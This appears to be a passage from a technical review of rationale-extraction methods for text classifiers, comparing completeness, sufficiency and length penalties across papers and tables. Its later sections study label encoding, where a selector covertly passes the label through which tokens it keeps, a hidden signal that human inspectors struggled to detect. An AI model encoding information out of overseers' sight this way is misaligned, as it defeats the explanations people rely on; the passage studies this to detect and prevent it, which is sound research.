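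### Scoring the complement with the classifier itself

An existing classifier can also score the complement. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) describes a method, first published in 2023, that keeps a trained classifier fixed. The method optimises a separate mask for each text so that the classifier gives the class a high score from the rationale and a low score from the complement. Without the complement term, the completeness score on film reviews drops from 0.518 to 0.304. The optimisation takes two to three minutes per text with BERT.

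Their later method, in the paper on self-training, produces the mask in one pass. A single network outputs both the class probabilities and a mask $m^c$ for each class $c$. The training program builds one input that keeps the masked-in words and another, $\bar x^c$, that fades them out, and runs both through the same network $M$. The complement term is

$$\max\bigl(M(\bar x^c)_c-\alpha,\;0\bigr),$$

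so the probability of the class only has to fall to $\alpha$. These extra passes train the mask alone, while the classifier learns only from unaltered text. This avoids the interlocking problem, and classification F1 on the film reviews was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier. The completeness scores were 0.851 on films and 0.697 on biology abstracts, about twice and one and a half times those of the three-network model. On the abstracts, however, the sufficiency score of 0.088 was worse than either model's in the table.

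The drawback is a narrower meaning of completeness. No network is trained here to predict the label from the remaining text, so the rationale may be complete for this classifier while another reader could still recover the label from that text. That is acceptable if the purpose is to explain the classifier, but it doesn't meet Yu and colleagues' definition.

### Other uses of the unselected text

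*Learning from the Best* (Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2021) moved the adversary to the networks' internal vectors. A guide network reads the whole text, and a discriminator learns to tell its vector from the one the predictor computes from the rationale. The selector and predictor learn to make the two vectors indistinguishable, so evidence missing from the rationale should show up as a difference between them. Without the guide and the discriminator, recall on beer smell fell from 45.6 to 34.5 per cent, while precision and the share of words selected hardly changed. This is arithmetically impossible if all three figures pool the words of all reviews, though averaging review by review might explain it. Training also penalises the information in the guide's vector, so the vector may omit the second of two redundant complaints.

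*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) minimises the dependence between the label and the unselected text, given the rationale. This criterion is equivalent to sufficiency, not completeness. If the unselected text adds nothing once the rationale is known, then $p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$, but the unselected text may still contain a second copy of the evidence.

The next year's method does the reverse. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, drop the prediction loss on the rationale. One predictor learns from full texts and from complements, and the selector maximises the divergence between its two outputs, subject to the usual penalties on length and continuity. With ideal predictors, the average divergence is

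$$\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(Y\mid X)\,\Vert\,p(Y\mid R^c)\bigr)\bigr]=H(Y\mid R^c)-H(Y\mid X).$$

Since $H(Y\mid X)$ is fixed, this trains for completeness alone. On the four-word text with a limit of two words, it favours $\{a,c\}$ (divergence 0.49) over $\{a,b\}$ (divergence zero), even though nobody could predict the class from $\{a,c\}$.

The aim is to avoid misleading correlations, such as the one between a beer's taste and its appearance rating. While the comments on appearance remain in the text, removing those on taste does not affect the predicted appearance rating, so the selector is rewarded no more for choosing them than for choosing noise. But once the appearance comments are in the rationale, taste is the best remaining clue to the rating. Moving the taste comments into the rationale then increases the divergence too, so only the length penalty keeps them out.

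At a selection rate of about 10 per cent, the 2024 method's overlap with human annotations for palate had an F1 of 63.5, compared with 53.1 for the 2023 method and 52.4 for a standard selector and predictor. For appearance at 30 per cent, the 2023 and 2024 methods scored almost the same, at 73.4 and 73.5.

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists DARE among the successors of the three-player game. DARE reduces the mutual information between the rationale $R$ and the rest of the text $R^c$. If the rationale is sufficient, this mutual information is an upper bound on the information $R^c$ contains about $Y$, because $I(Y;R^c)\le I(R;R^c)$. The bound is probably high in practice, because any two parts of a review share a topic and an author.

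Several recent methods, unlike the 2026 work on microscope slides, have no completeness term. *Learn from A Rationalist* trains its selector with a prediction loss and a target length. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) uses an adversary to select tokens that push the predictor towards a wrong class, but doesn't test what the complement reveals. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) works mainly with tables of features. It replaces part of each unselected feature with a random draw from that feature's own distribution, so that a blank can't serve as a signal. It also raises the sparsity weight with the square of the training time. The method is designed to find the smallest set that preserves the prediction, so it leaves out redundant evidence.

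## How the penalties interact when used together

A method that aims for all three criteria must combine several penalties in one loss, and each penalty changes the effect of the others. Bhat and colleagues added the penalties step by step. They had 100 labelled texts per class with human-marked rationales, and many unlabelled texts. A BERT teacher model learns from the labelled texts to predict both the class and the rationale, then labels the unlabelled texts. A student model learns from those labels and becomes the next teacher.

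For an unlabelled text $u$, let $y_T$ and $r_T$ be the teacher's class and rationale, and $p_S$ the student's class probabilities. The sufficiency loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}=-\log p_S(y_T\mid u\odot r_T),$$

which is low when the student can reach the teacher's label from the rationale alone. The completeness loss is again the negative entropy of the prediction on the complement, and the coherence loss again counts selected tokens and switches. Bhat and colleagues add all three, with equal weights, to the ordinary loss for copying the teacher.

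The next table compares the selected words with the words people marked, in per cent, on film reviews (Movies) and sentence pairs (e-SNLI). In every row, the student gives more weight to labels the teacher was confident about.

| Losses | Movies, precision | Movies, recall | Movies, F1 | e-SNLI, precision | e-SNLI, recall | e-SNLI, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 19.6 | 92.2 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 10.7 | 16.2 |
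| With sparsity | 19.8 | 61.3 | 29.9 | 19.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| With sparsity and completeness | 24.2 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 12.8 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Full model | 28.4 | 41.3 | 33.5 | 17.4 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

Bhat and colleagues write that sufficiency alone makes the model select the entire text. On Movies it certainly selects too much, but the figures imply less than the whole text. Another variant selected 96.4 per cent of the words that people had marked, at a precision of 9.1 per cent. If these figures pool all tokens, people marked at most 9.4 per cent of the text, and sufficiency alone selected at most 44 per cent of it. On e-SNLI, sufficiency alone recovers only about a tenth of the marked words, so there is no sign that it tends towards selecting the entire text there.

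Recall divided by precision equals the length of the selection relative to the human-marked text. On Movies, this ratio fell from 4.7 to 3.1 with sparsity, and to 2.1 with completeness. Sparsity hardly changed precision, so it removed marked and unmarked words in about the same proportion, while completeness removed mostly unmarked words. It is surprising that completeness shortened the selection, because the penalty should lengthen a rationale by pulling in the remaining evidence.

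This may be because only the coherence loss acts directly on the student's own mask. The sufficiency and completeness losses hide words according to the teacher's rationale, which is fixed while the student learns. They train the student's classifier and affect the student's choice of words only through the encoder that classification and word selection share.

This design also suggests why completeness might hurt on e-SNLI. The first teacher selected only 5.2 per cent of the marked words in that dataset, so the text it left out still contained nearly all the evidence. The completeness loss then trains the student to be uncertain about text that contains enough evidence for the answer.

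How much completeness hurt on e-SNLI is unclear. The reported F1 is 5.7, but the reported precision and recall give 9.5. Another row, for the full model without the coherence loss, has an F1 of 18.3. If "coherence" there means only the penalty on breaks, that row has the same setting as the one that scored 5.7. Bhat and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between runs. The full model also scores below the version with only sufficiency and sparsity, so the table gives no evidence that completeness helped on this dataset.

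The benefit on Movies is also modest. Token F1 was 32.5 for the initial teacher, which used none of these losses, and 33.5 for the full model. Classification F1 rose from 67 to 75, but it was already 71 with sufficiency alone. The test set has only 200 reviews, so each figure has a sampling error of about three points.

Bhat and colleagues also found that sparsity without completeness made the rationales unstable across rounds of self-training. Their graph compares sufficiency plus sparsity with sufficiency plus completeness, so it can't separate the effect of adding completeness from that of dropping sparsity. After about ten rounds, the rationales drifted on most datasets anyway as the teacher's errors accumulated, so training had to stop early.

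### Which way each penalty pushes

If the penalties act directly on the mask and each selected token adds a length penalty, the basic conflict is easiest to see by comparing the mask that selects every token with the mask that selects none.

| Penalty | Nothing selected | Everything selected |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | High | Lowest |
| Completeness | High | Lowest |
| Length | Zero | Highest |
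| Breaks | Zero | Zero |

Sufficiency and completeness both favour selecting the whole input. They differ in which words they favour adding first, but this matters only when the rationale's length is limited.

Brinner and Zarrieß's work on mask optimisation is the cleanest test of this, because the classifier stays fixed and only the masks change. In their experiments on film reviews, they left out one penalty at a time. The scores are again averages over 19 rationale lengths.

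| Penalty left out | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Completeness score (higher is better) | Token F1 with human marks | Span F1 with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.518 | 0.473 | 0.163 |
| Completeness | 0.052 | 0.304 | 0.396 | 0.123 |
| Sparsity | 0.120 | 0.266 | 0.349 | 0.046 |
| Smoothness | 0.036 | 0.535 | 0.447 | 0.091 |

Removing the sparsity penalty worsens both scores more than removing the completeness penalty does. Without a limit on length, the mask can satisfy the other penalties by keeping nearly every word, so its values would be a poor guide to which words matter most. The completeness penalty also improves sufficiency here, perhaps because it moves words that repeat the evidence up the ranking. The smoothness penalty makes the rationale look more like human phrases but slightly worsens completeness.

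Brinner and Zarrieß penalise the square of the average mask value, so each additional word adds more to the penalty than the last. Going from 10 to 20 per cent of the text adds 0.03 times the penalty's weight, while going from 40 to 50 per cent adds 0.09 times. This discourages keeping the whole text but adds little for the first few words, so a short rationale is less likely to lose all its words than under a penalty that adds the same amount for every word.

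A fixed price can empty a rationale abruptly. In the four-word text, where either $\{a,b\}$ or $\{c,d\}$ raises the output from 0.5 to 0.95, let the loss be

$$-\log p(\text{rationale})+c\,\max\bigl(p(\text{complement})-0.5,\,0\bigr)+\lambda\,|r|.$$

With no completeness penalty ($c=0$), the best mask is a whole pair until $\lambda$ reaches 0.32, and empty after that. With $c=0.5$, the best mask has three words until $\lambda$ reaches 0.225, two until 0.32, and none after that. With $c=1$, it goes directly from three words to none at 0.36. A stronger completeness penalty keeps the third word in the mask up to a higher $\lambda$, but at $c=1$ it also eliminates the range where two words are best. Raising $\lambda$ slightly to shorten the rationale may therefore remove all of it.

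### Mis-set weights for length and breaks

The penalty on breaks causes a different problem. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) varied the penalty weights in experiments on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their model reads the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicant accuses a state of violating. The rationale is a set of whole paragraphs, with a target length of 30 per cent of the paragraphs in the case. The last column measures agreement with the paragraphs that the court itself cited. If the court cited ten, for example, the score is the share of the model's top ten paragraphs that the court also cited. All figures are averages over five runs on development data, with standard deviations for length.

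| Sparsity weight | Weight on breaks | Paragraphs selected | Classification F1 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90.3% ± 19.3 | 73.3 | 35.1 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 30.3% ± 2.7 | 72.9 | 36.8 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 31.7% ± 1.1 | 73.2 | 39.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 35.7% ± 5.6 | 71.1 | 38.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 31.3% ± 2.5 | 73.2 | 34.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.4% ± 20.6 | 72.8 | 23.9 |

With no sparsity penalty, the model keeps almost the entire input. A weight of 0.01 is enough to bring the rationale to the target length, while a weight of 1 makes the length less accurate and lowers classification F1 by about two points. The penalty pushes the length toward the target equally strongly however far away it is, so a large weight probably makes the selection overshoot in both directions.

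The penalty on breaks raised the average selection to about half the paragraphs. In a case with 25 paragraphs, of which eight isolated ones are relevant, selecting those eight produces 16 switches among 24 neighbouring pairs. With both weights at 0.1, the penalty is 0.067 for breaks and 0.002 for missing the length target. Selecting all 25 paragraphs gives no penalty for breaks and 0.070 for length. The total penalty is therefore nearly the same for the right answer and the entire case, and the extra text can only help the prediction. A single block of eight would have a far lower penalty than either, but it would leave out relevant paragraphs.

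Chalkidis and colleagues dropped the penalty on breaks, which makes sense when selecting paragraphs that are readable on their own. It is more tempting to keep the penalty when selecting individual words, but Brinner and Zarrieß found in their work on self-training that strengthening it soon led to models that selected every word or none.

Their alternative, taken from the mask optimisation method, builds continuity into the mask. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$, and the mask value of word $j$ is

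$$m_j=\operatorname{sigmoid}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,e^{-(i-j)^2/\sigma_i}\Bigr).$$

A separate penalty keeps the spread $\sigma_i$ close to 3. At that value, words next to a given word receive 72 per cent of its weight, words two places away receive 26 per cent and words three places away receive 5 per cent. An important word is therefore selected along with its context. This penalty depends only on the spreads, so selecting everything or nothing doesn't lower it.

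### A completeness loss that rewards an informative complement

Chalkidis and colleagues also adapted the margin loss from the three-player game. Let $L_p$ be the classification loss on the rationale, $L_p^c$ the loss on the complement, and $h$ the margin. They add

$$\lambda_g\bigl[\max(L_p-L_p^c+h,\,0)+L_p^c\bigr]$$

to the total loss. The last term is there to make the network good at classifying the complement, since otherwise it could meet the margin by simply being bad at it. In the three-player game, however, the complement predictor minimises that term while the selector works against it. Here one network minimises the whole sum, and the expression in brackets equals

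$$\max(L_p+h,\,L_p^c).$$

Raising $L_p^c$ never lowers this expression. While the complement is too informative, the two $L_p^c$ terms cancel and only the loss on the rationale remains. Once the margin is met, a more informative complement lowers the expression. Unless the program blocks some of the gradients, which the paper does not mention, minimizing this loss does not push the selector to make the rationale complete.

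The test results fit this interpretation. The next table shows the two erasure scores, the classification F1 from the complement, and agreement with a legal expert who marked 50 cases.

| Penalties | Sufficiency score | Completeness score | F1 from complement | Agreement with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 0.063 | 0.181 | 58.8 ± 1.5 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
| Sparsity and margin loss | 0.069 | 0.171 | 59.0 ± 1.5 | 48.9 ± 6.5 |
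| Sparsity and dissimilar vectors | 0.043 | 0.156 | 59.6 ± 2.7 | 50.9 ± 3.2 |
| Sparsity and singularity | 0.040 | 0.204 | 55.9 ± 2.8 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |

The third row replaces the margin with a penalty on the similarity between the vectors for the rationale and the complement. Two very different vectors can both reveal the label, and the term that improves classification from the complement remains. The weight on this penalty was only 0.001, so the fall in the completeness score to 0.156 may be little more than variation between runs.

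*Singularity*, the new penalty in the last row, compares the rationale with a random selection instead of the complement. Each time the model processes a case, training draws random paragraphs up to the target length and penalises the rationale if it doesn't predict better than they do. The penalty is weaker when the rationale and the random selection overlap. Chalkidis and colleagues introduced it because a rationale with two of three relevant paragraphs can easily predict better than its complement, even though a better selection exists.

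Singularity has the best average in every column, but the advantage is uncertain. Agreement with the expert is 1.7 points higher than with sparsity alone, which has a standard deviation of 5.7. The F1 from the complement is 2.9 points lower, which is more convincing but still only about one standard deviation. Part of the improvement may come from also training the network to classify from the random selections, which prepares it for cases with missing paragraphs.

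None of these penalties can fully separate the rationale from the complement in this model, because two transformer layers mix information between paragraphs before the mask is applied. As Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge, the paragraphs that remain can therefore contain information from the removed ones.

### Fitting the classifier to the rationale

A penalty on a rationale can be lowered in two ways, by choosing different words or by changing how the classifier reacts to the words already chosen. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *UNIREX*, rely mainly on the second. Their system has a classifier and an extractor that scores every token, and the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens serve as rationales. These fixed lengths replace a sparsity penalty. The total loss is

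$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha_c\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}+\alpha_s\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}+\alpha_p\mathcal L_{\text{plaus}},$$

where the last term trains the extractor to match human marks. With $\mathrm{CE}$ for cross-entropy on the true label, the other two penalties are

$$\mathcal L_{\text{comp}}=\max\bigl(-m_c,\;\mathrm{CE}(x)-\mathrm{CE}(x\setminus r)\bigr)+m_c,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{suff}}=\max\bigl(-m_s,\;\mathrm{CE}(r)-\mathrm{CE}(x)\bigr)+m_s.$$

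The margins $m_c$ and $m_s$ stop the classifier from lowering the loss indefinitely, for instance by becoming ever more wrong about the complement. Chan and colleagues found that $\alpha_c=\alpha_s=0.5$ usually worked best. With these weights, the two $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ terms cancel until either margin is reached, leaving half of $\mathrm{CE}(r)-\mathrm{CE}(x\setminus r)$ plus a constant. The joint penalty then compares the rationale directly with the complement, as the margin loss in the three-player game does.

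The combined penalties were tested on SST, a set of single sentences from film reviews, with an extractor that shares its encoder with the classifier. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Penalties | Completeness score | Sufficiency score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness only | 0.350 ± 0.048 | 0.310 ± 0.049 | 93.6% |
| Sufficiency only | 0.166 ± 0.003 | 0.152 ± 0.012 | 94.2% |
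| Both | 0.302 ± 0.039 | 0.113 ± 0.013 | 93.7% |

Training for completeness alone makes the classifier lose confidence when the rationale is missing, but doesn't train it to predict well from the rationale alone. Adding sufficiency corrects this and lowers completeness by 0.048, about as much as it varies between seeds. Adding completeness to training for sufficiency alone improves both scores. This is the clearest case for using the two together among the ablations here, although it covers only one dataset of short texts.

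Selecting the top tokens isn't differentiable, so neither penalty can train the extractor's final layer. When the extractor and classifier are separate networks, the extractor learns only from human marks, with or without the penalties. Adding the penalties still improved the completeness score from 0.142 to 0.319 and the sufficiency score (lower is better) from 0.255 to 0.167, while accuracy fell from 94.9 to 93.8 per cent. Since the extractor's training was the same in both cases, the improvement must come almost entirely from the classifier.

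Chan and colleagues also trained classifiers to fit unoptimised rationales. Some of these rationales came from Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Using more steps along the path makes the method more accurate but slower.

| Classifier | Source of the rationale | Completeness score | Sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
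| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | 0.119 | 0.258 |
| Ordinary | Integrated Gradients, 1,000 steps | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| Trained to fit | Integrated Gradients, 3 steps | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Trained to fit | Human marks | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| Trained to fit | Reverse of the human marks | 0.242 | 0.357 |
| Trained to fit | Random scores | 0.171 | 0.327 |

A classifier trained to fit random scores gets a higher completeness score than an ordinary classifier with three-step Integrated Gradients. Training on reversed human marks, which rank the least relevant words highest, gives as good a completeness score as training on the original marks. The penalty can evidently make a classifier perform worse when almost any kind of word is removed. Sufficiency is harder to produce this way, and the classifiers trained on random scores and reversed marks both do worse on it than the ordinary one.

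The table also shows that most of one apparent gain in faithfulness makes up for an inaccurate attribution method. Fitting the classifier to three-step Integrated Gradients raises the completeness score from 0.119 to 0.292, but running Integrated Gradients for 1,000 steps on the ordinary classifier reaches 0.278, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.051. The trained version is much faster, at 8 milliseconds per text instead of almost two seconds. The evidence for the extractor with a shared encoder is stronger, since its sufficiency score of 0.113 is well below the 0.195 of the 1,000-step method and it takes under a millisecond per text.

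Chan and colleagues report a 32.9 per cent improvement over the strongest baselines on a score that averages faithfulness, agreement with human-marked rationales and task performance. Each measure is first rescaled between the worst and best methods in the comparison. Without training on human-marked rationales, the improvement over the strongest baseline was 9.2 per cent. Neither figure measures the effect of the sufficiency and completeness penalties alone.

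### Protecting the classifier from the penalties

Using human rationales to alter a classifier can be worthwhile if the aim is to improve it. Bhat and colleagues applied their sufficiency and completeness losses to human rationales without self-training, and accuracy with 600 examples rose from 76 to 82.5 per cent. But someone who wants to explain an existing classifier needs it to stay unchanged.

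Brinner and Zarrieß's self-training method partly protects the classifier from the penalties by training it only on unaltered text. But the same encoder also produces the mask, so the penalties can still change the classifier's internal representations. On film reviews, the method scored 0.851 on completeness, only slightly above the 0.827 that Shapley value sampling achieved on an ordinary classifier, and both scored −0.029 on sufficiency. Shapley value sampling adds words in random order and credits each with the resulting change in output, which takes hundreds of runs per text. On the biology abstracts, self-training was better on completeness (0.697 against 0.587) and worse on sufficiency (0.088 against −0.012).

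Brinner and Zarrieß did not remove the penalties one by one in this later work, but one of their baselines helps show where the gain comes from. This baseline is a network trained to reproduce masks that were optimised separately for each text on an ordinary classifier. Its agreement with human marks on film reviews, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, was 0.565, compared with 0.428 for the optimised masks and 0.567 for self-training. Nearly all the improvement in agreement can therefore come from learning across many texts, which averages out the quirks of individual masks, without training the classifier jointly.

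*Are Compact Rationales Free?* freezes the classifier and trains only a small selector of slide tiles. The loss has two sufficiency terms with a confidence threshold $\tau$, a completeness term that penalises confidence above $\beta$ on the dropped tiles, a penalty on the selection's spatial spread, and a small budget term. The completeness term has the same form as the one in self-training, so it stops acting once confidence on the dropped tiles falls to $\beta$. The budget and spread terms can then shrink the selection until the $\tau$ or $\beta$ limit applies again. If $\beta$ were very low, the completeness term would stay active on slides where tumour tissue is everywhere and force the selector to keep much of the slide.

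Training the classifier together with the selector reduced validation AUC, a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes, by more than 15 points within two epochs. The paper attributes this to a conflict with the classification objective. One likely reason is that, if the dropped tiles still show a tumour, the completeness term trains the classifier to ignore it. UNIREX lost about one point of accuracy on short sentences, so the drop from joint training seems to depend heavily on the data and the model.

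Freezing the classifier doesn't guarantee a shorter rationale. The paper measures length as the number of top-ranked tiles the classifier needs to reach 90 per cent confidence in the true class. For TransMIL, a transformer classifier, the new selector reduced this number by 32 to 56 per cent on three datasets. But TransMIL has no tile ranking of its own, so the selector was compared with a substitute ranking that may be poor. For CLAM-SB, an attention-based classifier that needed only about 1.1 tiles on breast cancer slides, the selector raised the number to about 3.9. The selector's losses reward a quick rise in confidence, but the completeness term also favours tiles that repeat the evidence.

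The choice of tiles can matter little when evidence is plentiful. When TransMIL used only 32 tiles per slide, its test AUC on lung cancer was 0.954 with the selector's tiles and 0.969 with random ones. The selector's tiles did slightly better than random ones on breast cancer (0.885 against 0.881) and prostate cancer (0.945 against 0.931). A sufficiency penalty gives little guidance on such slides because almost any selection satisfies it.

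## How a selector can pass on the label through its choice of tokens

A select-then-predict model seems to need none of these penalties to make its rationales faithful, because the predictor never receives the tokens that the selector leaves out. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) bases a guarantee of faithfulness on this. In its system, FRESH, a BERT classifier first learns the task from full texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every token an importance score. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring tokens, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, up to a fixed length. Finally, a second BERT classifier learns the task from the extracted text alone. The guarantee holds even if the importance scores describe the first classifier badly, because the second classifier can use only what the extractor kept.

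The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly on some tasks. Given 30 per cent of each film review, the best version of FRESH had an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. With 20 per cent of the text, it scored 0.67 against 0.68 on the reading comprehension set MultiRC, but 0.81 against 0.90 on single sentences from film reviews.

But the guarantee covers only the step from the rationale to the prediction. The selector reads the whole text, so any word can affect the prediction by changing which tokens the selector keeps. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't readily explain why the extractor chose a particular rationale. In the worst case, called label encoding, the selector itself classifies the text and uses the rationale only to pass the result to the predictor.

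### A label in the position of a word

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example in which the full text always determines a two-class label. The selector works out the label, then keeps only the first word if the review is negative and only the last word if it is positive. It keeps "The" from the restaurant review. That word is useless as evidence, but the predictor receives it followed by nineteen blanks and can tell from its position that the review is negative. By the label-based definitions, this rationale is perfectly sufficient, and it is as short as a non-empty rationale can be.

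The information is in the mask. A rationale $R$ consists of a mask $Z$ and the kept words $X_Z$, so its information about the label splits into two parts:

$$I(Y;R)=I(Y;Z)+I(Y;X_Z\mid Z).$$

With balanced classes, the label contains one bit. Here the first term accounts for all of it and the second is zero. If the selector kept "cold" and "ignored" instead, most of the information would come from the words.

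Removing the blanks would hide the position, but a selector could still vary the number of words or choose between a full stop and a comma. Trained models produce rationales that look like such codes. The label-aware selector of Yu and colleagues, trained without a complement predictor, kept only ". looks", "no" and "no" from a beer review that compared the drink to swamp water and called it "pretty gross". *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example, which it describes as cherry-picked, in which a standard model kept only a full stop from a favourable review and still predicted the right class. Yu and colleagues think such codes are less likely when the model predicts a rating, as in the 2016 work of Lei and colleagues, because a rating gives the selector more feedback than a class does.

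### Why a stricter length limit favours codes

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that a selector can minimize the usual training loss by encoding the label in its choice of features. Their first lemma assumes that the input determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty grows with the number of selected features. Under these assumptions, if the selector and predictor train together, the optimal selector keeps at most one feature per input. The proof reserves a feature position for each class. The selector computes the class and keeps only the feature at that position, and the predictor learns which position stands for which class. When the label is uncertain, different masks can stand for different label probabilities.

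Even a very short rationale can encode the label in the choice of which words to keep. A balanced two-class label needs only one bit. There are 20 ways to keep one word of a twenty-word review, which is enough to encode 4.3 bits, and 190 ways to keep two.

A price per token makes the code more attractive. For the restaurant review, the full-text classifier gives *negative* a probability of 0.92, and the words "cold" and "ignored" give it 0.90. A selector with a code could pass on the full-text probability with one word. If each token costs $\lambda$, the total losses are:

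| Rationale | Loss | At $\lambda=0$ | At $\lambda=0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | $0.083+20\lambda$ | 0.083 | 0.483 |
| "cold", "ignored" | $0.105+2\lambda$ | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| One word, used as a code | $0.083+\lambda$ | 0.083 | 0.103 |

Without a length penalty, the code has no advantage over keeping the whole review. With any positive penalty, the code is the best of the three, and its lead grows as the penalty increases. A hard length limit has a similar effect, because a tight limit may exclude part of the evidence but always leaves room for a code.

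Jethani and colleagues found this in practice with L2X, a method that trains a selector and predictor together under a fixed limit on the number of features. On images of handwritten digits, they tried limits from 1 to 200 pixels and chose the smallest one that kept accuracy within 5 per cent of a full-image model's, which was a single pixel per image. The model classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly from that pixel, compared with 97.8 per cent for the full images.

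The second lemma concerns features that only determine which other features matter. The paper's example is a patient with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that cardiac imaging best predicts the risk of death, while a normal level may make a chest X-ray more useful. A selector can use the troponin level to choose the relevant test and keep only that test. The predictor can then use the choice of test to select the right rule, so the optimal selector leaves troponin out, although it matters for every patient. The omission is harder to notice than a stray full stop because everything in the rationale is relevant.

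In synthetic data with one such deciding feature, L2X and two similar methods selected it for 24 to 62 per cent of inputs. According to the lemma, they should never select it, but training did not always reach the optimum, and L2X sometimes had room for an extra feature.

### Whether a completeness penalty rules codes out

Yu and colleagues argue that their completeness condition excludes codes. A selector that keeps only "The" violates the condition because both complaints remain in the complement, where they still reveal the label. In *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Zheng and colleagues reply that a selector can keep all the evidence and add a code to it. In their code, the selector keeps the first word of a positive text and the first two words of a negative one. It would keep "The soup" along with "cold" and "ignored" from the restaurant review. This rationale looks reasonable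 because it contains the complaints, but the predictor may respond only to the number of opening words.

Whether this reply defeats the formal condition depends on what the complement looks like. In Yu and colleagues' definition, the complement has a blank wherever the selector kept a word. An ideal complement predictor could therefore recover the label by counting the blanks at the start, and the condition would still fail. But Carton and colleagues gave some comments the wrong masks so that their complement predictor couldn't rely on blanks, which would also hide the code. An imperfect complement predictor may also miss a code that the main predictor has learned, because the selector is trained to help the main predictor and hinder the complement predictor.

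A penalty on each selected token would discourage extra words like "The soup" once the rationale contained all the evidence. But a penalty for missing a target length can make the selector add filler, and it can then encode the label in its choice of filler without increasing the penalty.

Another construction from Zheng and colleagues uses no arbitrary signal. A black-box classifier first classifies the full text, and the selector then keeps the three most positive words if the class is positive or the three most negative if it is negative. Suppose the classifier labels a mostly negative review positive because of the restaurant's name. The selector would keep the few words of praise and the predictor would output *positive*, but neither the name nor the complaints would appear in the rationale. A single network can learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the resulting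 model looks like any other select-then-predict model.

People could detect this if they understood how the selector works, so Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable two selectors were. They replaced single words in film-review sentences with near-synonyms. When the prediction stayed the same, the rationale still changed in 34 per cent of cases for the HardKuma model and 23 per cent for the score-function model. With HardKuma, over 70 per cent of the changes affected a word other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would average 40. These results suggest that people would have trouble noticing if the two models encoded labels, though they don't show that the models do so.

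### Codes that develop during training

A code can also begin by accident, as *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* explains. Suppose full stops reveal nothing about the label, but an untrained selector happens to keep a full stop from 55 per cent of positive reviews and 45 per cent of negative ones, and a comma from the rest. The predictor learns that a full stop makes *positive* slightly more likely. The selector can then lower its loss by keeping full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the association until it becomes a reliable code. The label $Y$ is independent of the token $T$ in the data, so $P(Y\mid T)=P(Y)$, but not in the rationales that a particular selector $g$ produces, where $P(Y\mid T,g)\neq P(Y)$.

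To show that a predictor can exploit uninformative selections, the paper trained a selector only on the penalties for length and continuity, so it kept an arbitrary 10 per cent of each review about a beer's smell. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training reviews, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments.

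However, the first predictor did poorly on validation reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training reviews. Ten per cent of an average beer review is about 14 words, usually enough to identify the review, so a large network can learn the labels one by one. The figure of 58 per cent may also be too low, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments. The experiment shows that high training accuracy is weak evidence of a rationale's quality, but it doesn't show that selectors develop codes that work on new texts.

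*Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models* (Holvoet, 2025) provides that evidence. The thesis uses FEVER, where each input is a claim and a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it. A classifier that reads the passage without the claim is right only 56 per cent of the time. Holvoet trained the information bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues with an extra penalty for selecting words from the claim. The run with the best validation accuracy kept 10 per cent of the input and nothing from the claim, yet classified 80 per cent of test cases correctly. Since accuracy is so low with the passage alone, most of the improvement over guessing must come from the claim, through the selector's choice of words from the passage. A full-text classifier given the same rationales was right 49 per cent of the time.

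One rationale that led to the right answer contained little besides repetitions of "papua", "guinea" and "indonesia". Holvoet looked for a code for the label in the selected words but could not find one.

Codes also appeared without the extra penalty. In seven ordinary runs at each of two rationale lengths, the selector kept between 2 and 94 per cent of the claim, depending on the random seed. Some of the runs that kept only 2 to 4 per cent still had a test accuracy of 75 to 77 per cent. Someone who trained a single model and checked only its accuracy could easily end up with one of these models.

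### Training against codes

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* adds an attacker, a second selector that tries to pick tokens that make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select full stops from negative reviews. The predictor then learns to give each class a probability of 0.5 on the attacker's selections, which makes full stops a less reliable way for the first selector to pass on the label.

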